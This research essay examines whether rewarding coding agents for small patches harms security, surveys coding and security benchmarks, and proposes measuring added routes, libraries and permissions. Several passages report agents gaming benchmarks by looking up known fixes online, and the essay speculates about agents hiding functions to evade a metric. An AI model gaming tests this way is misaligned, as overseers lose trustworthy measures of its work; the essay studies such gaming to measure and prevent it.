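Penalising larger patches does the most harm on hard tasks because the agent has few successes to learn from. On an easy task, a group of eight attempts will often include both a small and a large passing patch, so training can penalise the large one and still reinforce the small one. On a hard task, only one attempt may pass. If that patch's excess is 0.2, its reward is −0.1, and standard GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. If its excess is 0.4, its reward is −0.3 and its advantage is −2.65, while each of the seven failures gets +0.38, so training would push the agent away from the only solution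 it found.

Subtracting the size of a known fix gives some protection against scoring a passing repair below a failure. If the known fix changes 70% of a function, the excess can't go above 0.3, so no passing repair scores that low. Without the subtraction, a perfect repair that has to change 40% of a function would score −0.3. The protection is weaker when the known fix is unusually short, for example because its developer called an existing function that the agent never found.

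### Repairs, migrations and features

The evidence that preferring smaller edits does little harm to task success comes from local repairs. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that pass rates mostly held steady after training. But no known fix in Zhu and colleagues' main test touched more than two lines, and they explicitly excluded new features and redesigns, where a broad rewrite may be intended. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated attempts to repair a vulnerability worked best when the model could fix it within one file. Across a whole project, later rounds often dealt with the side effects of earlier ones.

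SWE-bench Verified can't answer this question for larger changes, because 86% of its tasks involve only one file. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, from real projects in seven programming languages. The developers' versions changed 11.5 files and 261.6 lines on average. In one task, the agent has to switch 244 files of NASA's flight software to a new shared header file.

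The best of six models, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of these tasks, though newer models may do better. The agents failed mainly because they changed too little. Shi and colleagues examined two models closely and found that they changed about as many files as the developers on small tasks, but fewer than the developers when a task needed changes to more than about five files. They often edited the central files correctly but missed other code that called the changed functions, or settings and tests that also needed updating. Nobody had asked these agents to keep their patches small. A size penalty would probably make the problem worse, since each extra file would add to the penalty but earn no reward unless the agent found all the files that needed changing.

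By contrast, *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, found that failed patches were larger than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.6. Codex 5.3's failed patches had a median of 758 lines, compared with 485 for its successful ones, and it typically made 13 edits in a failed run and 5 in a successful one. Some of these large patches may therefore come from repeated attempts to fix a bad solution. Harder tasks may also need more code, which would explain why Qwen3's failed patches were larger even though it made about as many edits in failed runs as in successful ones.

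These findings are compatible, because an agent can write too many lines in the files it knows about and miss other files that need changes. In that case, a penalty on lines would do less damage than a penalty on the number of files. Goel and colleagues found that only about 11% of the code blocks in a typical agent's patch were unneeded, so if a penalty makes an agent cut much more than that, the agent has to find a more compact solution or leave out something the task requires.

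### How large are security fixes?

Most security fixes are small. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) compared more than 4,000 security fixes from 682 open-source projects with over 6,000 other bug fixes.

| Measure | Security fixes | Other bug fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median lines changed | 7 | 16 |
| Changed more than 100 lines | 6% | About 20% |
| Changed only one file | 70% | 55% |
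| Changed only one function | 59% | 42% |
| Deleted no blocks of code | 78% | 66% |
| Made the program shorter | 9% | 18% |

(An edit to existing lines counts as an update, not a deletion.)

About a quarter of all fixes left the program's length unchanged, so roughly two thirds of the security fixes must have made it longer. Many of these edited existing lines as well as adding new ones.

The median fix was still 7 lines in newer data. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measured 18,726 fixes for published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The mean was 15.7 lines, and only 1.8% of fixes were above 100 lines (after excluding deletions of whole drivers and file systems). But kernel developers often split their work into several patches. When Beale grouped patches that the same person had submitted within minutes of each other, the median rose to 12 lines and the mean to 51. These are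 upper estimates, since some of the grouped patches may be unrelated.

Security fixes can also change or remove existing checks. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) examined fixes for C and C++ programs and found that 56% of the most frequent kinds of action involved adding, changing or removing a check that runs before an operation. Removing such a check was almost as common as adding one, perhaps because developers often replace a faulty check with a better one.

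A modest penalty on patch size would therefore reduce the reward for most security fixes only slightly. At 0.01 per changed line, the median fix loses 0.07. A penalty on the length or complexity of the whole program would be worse, because it would penalise most security fixes and favour deleting old safeguards. *Fixing Vulnerabilities Potentially Hinders Maintainability* (2021) compared security patches with ordinary changes of similar size and concluded that security patches may make code harder to maintain, which is another reason not to reward low complexity alone.

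### Small fixes that miss part of the problem

An incomplete fix can be smaller than a complete one and still pass the tests. In 2012, Linux developers fixed a leak of uninitialised memory by adding one line to each of three functions in the same file. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) uses this case to show why some vulnerabilities need several patches. A vulnerability report often describes only one attack, so developers may block that one and find the others later. An agent rewarded for small patches would have reason to stop after the first function if the tests covered only that one. In the file-storage service, it might add the ownership check to the export route and leave the same flaw in the preview route.

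A small fix in the right place can still miss the cause of a bug. In another Linux case, developers added a check that a count was not too large. But the program stored the count as a signed number, so an attacker could pass the check by supplying a value that the program read as negative. The second fix, 18 days later, changed the variable's type on a single line. The complete repair was still tiny, so the first fix failed because the developers had misunderstood the bug, not because they had written too little code.

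Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced new errors, based on a manual review of 50 cases. The typical incomplete fix took half a year to correct. Qi and colleagues found incomplete first fixes for 641 of 25,113 vulnerabilities with public patches, or about 2.6%. Both estimates of incomplete fixes are probably too low, because public records often don't link a later correction to the original vulnerability.

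Beale found that small fixes needed fewer later corrections than large ones in 101,161 kernel fixes of all kinds, which suggests that small fixes are not usually incomplete. Fixes of one or two lines needed an average of 0.023 follow-up fixes within two years, compared with 0.094 for fixes of 11 to 20 lines and 0.351 for fixes of 81 to 160 lines. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete kernel fixes were modest in size, but most complete fixes are also modest in size.

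This is some support for preferring small patches, although small fixes may need fewer corrections because they address simpler bugs. Splitting a large fix into pieces would not obviously help. In Beale's fitted formula, expected follow-ups grow with a fix's size to the power of 0.7, so one 100-line fix would need about 0.33 follow-ups, while ten 10-line fixes would need about 0.69 in total. A reward that penalises each patch separately could encourage an agent to split its work without making the program more reliable.

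### Which defensive code is worth keeping?

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise 24 security-related programs over ten rounds, for example by adding features or improving performance. In one case, when asked to simplify the code, the model deleted a function that validated users' input. Two static analysers found nothing wrong because the database queries still used a safe format. The program had lost one of its two layers of protection, yet it would have scored better on a size or complexity metric.

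Rejecting changes that caused new analyser warnings did not prevent losses of security. According to a language model's review of the final code, security had worsened in 12 of 96 sequences without any safeguards and in 20 of 96 with the analyser. The number fell to 2 when the system also identified protective code in advance and refused changes that removed it.

That system also limited how many lines each round could add or delete. It completed 77% of the requested changes, while the unprotected system accepted all of them. Chen and colleagues didn't test the size limit separately from the other checks, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the limit caused. Their other results suggest that such a limit would be a crude safeguard. Requests for new features led to the most changed lines and the most new vulnerabilities. But among requests of the same kind, the correlation between changed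 lines and vulnerabilities was only 0.07 to 0.16.

Defensive code that a task doesn't need may also be worth removing. Such code was common in the oversized repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined, and they argue that large patches take longer to review and can hide errors that the tests miss. Some defensive code also suppresses errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model asked to improve performance replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignored every error. Similarly, if the export route can't find a file's owner and a fallback treats the file as public, the route leaks data instead of failing visibly.

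A check that refuses a suspicious request is usually safer than a fallback that lets the program continue, but both add branches and lines, so a size penalty applies to both. Developers could exempt checks on data from untrusted sources from the penalty, or test whether a safeguard still blocks an attack after the agent's change. None of these studies counted how many of the models' extra checks would stop a real attack, so it is unknown how much discouraging those checks would weaken security.

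### Code that agents extend over many rounds

Small patches may each be reasonable but together leave a program badly organised. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend their own code, across 36 projects with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and the existing code but no record of its earlier reasoning. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

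The researchers measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first gave each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, also have a total mass of 200. A program containing all eleven has an erosion of 0.5.

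Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one project, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared helper function.

Human code was less eroded, averaging 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that figure exaggerates the difference because each agent step was a whole set of new requirements, while each human step was one sampled commit from the project's history.

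The changes in real projects are similar. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that adopted coding agents with similar ones that didn't. Adoption raised static-analysis warnings by about 18% and cognitive complexity by about 39%, and the increases lasted. In *The Quiet Contributions*, 36.88% of agents' undiscussed pull requests raised cyclomatic complexity and only 3.23% lowered it. New features add some complexity, but agents seem to simplify little code to offset it.

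This may matter for security too. Chen and colleagues found that 43.7% of sequences with GPT-4o, an older model, had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) also found that vulnerabilities increased in later rounds, and that a large rise in complexity strongly predicted new ones. It recommends that a person review the code after at most three rounds.

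None of these studies rewarded agents for small patches, so they show that code can deteriorate without such a reward. A size penalty could help by discouraging duplicated code, but it could also discourage reorganisation. Adding an eighth command-line option in the same style as the other seven might take four lines, while rewriting all of them to use a shared helper might change 40. The penalty for the rewrite would apply immediately, but the rewrite would help only in later tasks.

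When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for cleaner code improved quality at first, but across the models tested, quality still deteriorated at about the same rate from stage to stage.

Developers could reduce the incentive to avoid reorganising code by training agents on sequences of related tasks and penalising the total size of the patches in each sequence. Writing the shared helper early would then lower the total penalty if later tasks needed it. Training would be more expensive, because each attempt would have to run through several tasks before receiving its full reward.

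## Should the metrics test agents rather than train them?

The metrics should test agents rather than train them, at least at first. No security benchmark seems to report how often agents add routes, libraries and permissions that a task doesn't need, and a test could measure this. Agents would also have less opportunity to game a test than a reward. In the meantime, developers can have a person approve such additions before merging a patch, or tell the agent to avoid them.

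### Selection and training

A reward changes the agent after every batch of attempts, so training can reinforce tricks that were rare at first, such as merging three routes into one. Developers can also favor these tricks when they use test scores to choose which model to release, but a test doesn't change the agent, so they can only choose among the models they have. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be about 2.5 above it.

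The pressure grows when a score becomes well known. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite SWE-bench Verified to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Developers who want a higher score can keep changing the training data and the agent's tools until they get one, which is a slow form of training on the test. According to Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier, citing flawed tests and contamination (models having already seen the answers).

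### How SusVibes works

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from features that human developers had first written insecurely and later repaired. The original release, LeiLiLab's *SusVibes*, had 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The version published in 2026 has 186 tasks and covers 79 types of weakness. The researchers made each task in three steps:

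1. They found a change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it, then went back to the version just before the fix.
2. One agent deleted the vulnerable feature from that version. Another wrote a request for the feature that did not mention security.
3. They ran functional and security tests on three versions. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

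People then checked every security test and rewrote those that depended on details of the developers' fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same problem in other coding benchmarks.

The table shows the share of tasks for which each agent's code worked, followed by the share for which it both worked and passed the security tests.

| Agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
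| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code most often, but 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. In one task, it had to write Django's password-checking function. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could use the timing difference to find out which usernames exist. The fake check looks unnecessary, and a metric based only on code size would score the insecure version higher.

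### Newer results

The models in the table are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but it both worked and avoided the flaw the task targeted only 24% to 36% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that progress remained slow, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead.

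Two researchers worked on both SusVibes and SecureVibe, the agent trained with security tests. Wang and colleagues used SusVibes only to test the agent, not to train it. On SusVibes tasks with unfamiliar types of weakness, the version trained with hints did best, producing working and secure code 19.2% of the time, up from 7.7% before training.

This arrangement works well for security tests, because new tasks show whether the agent has learned more than the answers to old ones. It would work less well for a count of routes, because an agent that had learned to hide new functions behind existing routes would do the same on new tasks, and the count would miss them there too.

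Agents can also game a benchmark without being trained on it. In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up known fixes for 163 of the 200 original SusVibes tasks, which raised its security score from 1.5% to 64%. Wang and colleagues saw agents searching online for the original patches and blocked them from retrieving code this way.

Another benchmark, *SecureVibeBench*, has 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects and combines functional tests with two kinds of security check. The best agent's code was both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases, according to PaperNotes' summary of the *SecureVibeBench* paper.

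None of these benchmarks seems to report added entry points, libraries or permissions. Zhao and colleagues compare seven security benchmarks by how much code the agent sees, the size of the expected patch, the number of weakness types, and whether they have functional tests, but not by any measure of exposure. SusVibes tasks have an average of 3.5 security tests each. These target the flaw that the original developers introduced, so they could miss a new debug route.

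### What maintainers reject

Tests miss other problems as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment with four maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified. METR gave them 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

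The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

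For each rejected patch, maintainers gave a main reason:

- The patch did not fix the problem, or the fix had bugs.
- The patch broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from code that failed tests to code that passed them but was of poor quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback.

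The study shows that passing tests is a weak guide to whether maintainers will accept a patch, but it can't show how often exposure is the reason they reject one. Maintainers had no separate category for security. METR also deleted stray debugging files before the review and told maintainers to ignore missing tests.

### Measuring added exposure

A new benchmark could reuse SusVibes tasks, since each comes with a repaired version of the feature. A script would start the program and list its routes, the operations each route offers, who may use them, and the program's open ports, libraries and permissions. It would do this for the program before the task (*O*), after the model's patch (*M*) and after the developer's patch (*D*). Two counts then describe the model's patch:

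added exposure = the number of items in *M* that are in neither *O* nor *D*

lost features = the number of items in both *O* and *D* that are missing from *M*

Comparing the lists item by item, rather than by length, keeps additions and removals separate. When the task is to close a route, the script should also count items that the developer removed and the model kept. The task description would have to name any required routes, because otherwise the script could count a required route as extra if the model gave it a different name.

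The table shows what the benchmark might report for the three patches to the export route. The line counts are invented.

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional tests | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Exploit tests (attempted attacks) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added entry points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Added libraries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost entry points | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changed lines of code | 3 | 40 | 25 |
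| Changed lines of tests | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Combining these results into one score would hide what went wrong with Patches B and C. Code and tests also need separate rows, since most of Patch A's lines are tests. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that benchmarks report both the resolve rate and the share of code a task needs, with developers' patches as a baseline.

Agents also need to be compared on the same tasks. An agent that solves only easy tasks may add little exposure because those tasks need little code. Zhao and colleagues handled a similar problem by comparing models only on SusVibes tasks that every model had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, even though Claude solved far more tasks overall.

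Two hundred tasks might be too few. If 10 of 200 patches added an unnecessary route, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. Running each agent several times would reduce the noise from its random choices, but only more tasks would show whether the result holds for other programs.

### Checking the score against experts

A good solution can differ from the developer's patch, so experts would need to judge whether the extra items are unnecessary. They should review patches by agents and developers without knowing who wrote them. For each added route, library or permission, they would say whether the task needs it, who could reach it, and whether they would approve it. They should also review some patches that the script did not flag, to find exposure it missed.

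At least two experts should review each patch independently. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so one expert's verdict is a poor standard. If two experts agree 85% of the time and the script agrees with each of them about 80% of the time, the script is nearly as reliable as another reviewer. If the script agrees with them only 60% of the time, developers shouldn't use it to rank agents.

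### When a reward would be justified

Four results together would justify trying the metric as a reward:

- Current agents add unnecessary exposure in a substantial share of working patches, perhaps 5% or more, even when told not to.
- Experts consider most of the flagged additions unnecessary, and some of them give attackers something useful.
- An agent told to lower the score by any means rarely succeeds without making the program more useful to attackers or less useful to its owners.
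- In a small training run, added exposure falls while the results of hidden functional and exploit tests stay the same or improve.

The 5% threshold is a judgment, and a company that runs agents on payment systems might choose a lower one. If unnecessary routes are very rare, most groups of attempts in GRPO would contain none, so the agent would learn little from the penalty. The metric would then be more useful as a check before merging.

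Developers could also try a milder form of training. Goel and colleagues suggest removing unneeded code from successful runs before a model learns to imitate them. Developers could similarly leave out runs that add unnecessary routes or libraries. The model would then train on fewer bad examples, but it would not get a higher score for getting around the metric.

### Asking a person before merging

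The same script could run on every patch before it is merged. If the patch adds a route, library or permission, the script would block the merge until a person approves it. For Patch B, the script would list the debug route and the new library, so the reviewer wouldn't have to find them among 40 changed lines.

This check has some advantages over a reward. It works with any agent, even one whose developers don't let outsiders train it, and with code that people write. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a mistaken penalty in training can change how the agent writes code in general. The reviewer can also consider context, since a new route may be fine on an internal test server but dangerous on a public one.

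However, the check can't find a missing safeguard. If an agent rewrites the export route and leaves out the ownership check, the patch adds nothing to the list. Reviewers may also start approving flagged additions without looking if most of them are legitimate.

None of the studies discussed here tested such a check. An experiment could follow METR's design and plant unnecessary routes and permissions in some of the patches. Half of the reviewers would see only the patch, and the other half would also see the list of additions. Comparing how many planted items each group catches would show whether the list helps. Comparing how many each reviewer catches in their first and last patches would show whether their attention fades.

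### Instructing the agent

Developers can also tell the agent not to add routes, libraries or permissions unless the task requires them, and to list any that it adds. This takes almost no effort, and similar instructions made edits smaller in tests on short functions. Nobody seems to have tested an instruction to limit exposure, but the evidence on instructions to write secure code is not very encouraging.

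All the agents in the SusVibes table had already received a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 22 to 28 out of 186, while the total that worked fell from 106 to 103. When the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses itself, only 93 solutions worked, of which 27 were secure. Compagna estimates that scores on the original version of the benchmark are uncertain by two or three percentage points, so the security gains could be partly due to chance.

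In Kabanov's study, simply telling the model to follow good security practice raised the share of working and secure solutions by 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in existing projects. Requiring the model to describe possible attacks before writing code raised the share to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Models sometimes included the right defence in their plans but left it out of the code.

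Wang and colleagues' results may explain why general advice does so little. Among 166 working SusVibes solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, those with an added protection against the relevant flaw were more likely to be secure (correlation 0.47). Solutions for which the agent had run any security test were slightly less likely to be secure (−0.19), perhaps because agents run more such tests on difficult tasks. Naming the type of weakness barely helped the model that Wang and colleagues were training, while giving it specific attack inputs and the expected safe behaviour helped more.

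An instruction to limit exposure is more specific than advice to be secure, and it might be easier to follow, because the agent can compare the program's routes and libraries before and after its work. But it wouldn't make the agent write safer code inside the routes that the task requires.

Telling an agent to keep its changes small and match the existing code could make the code less safe. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested agents on 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks, in which the surrounding code was either secure or insecure. The average gap in results between the two settings was 35.4%. Agents copied vulnerabilities more often when told to follow the existing style. They did so less often when told to be careful about security, but they did not stop. When asked about their choices, agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9%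 of cases. In the file-storage service, an agent that models a new preview route on the faulty export route might also leave out the ownership check.

The proposed benchmark could compare these options by running the same agent on the same tasks with no instruction, with an instruction about exposure, and with that instruction plus a required list of additions. If the instruction removes most of the unnecessary routes and libraries, a check before merging would catch few more, and a reward would add little benefit.
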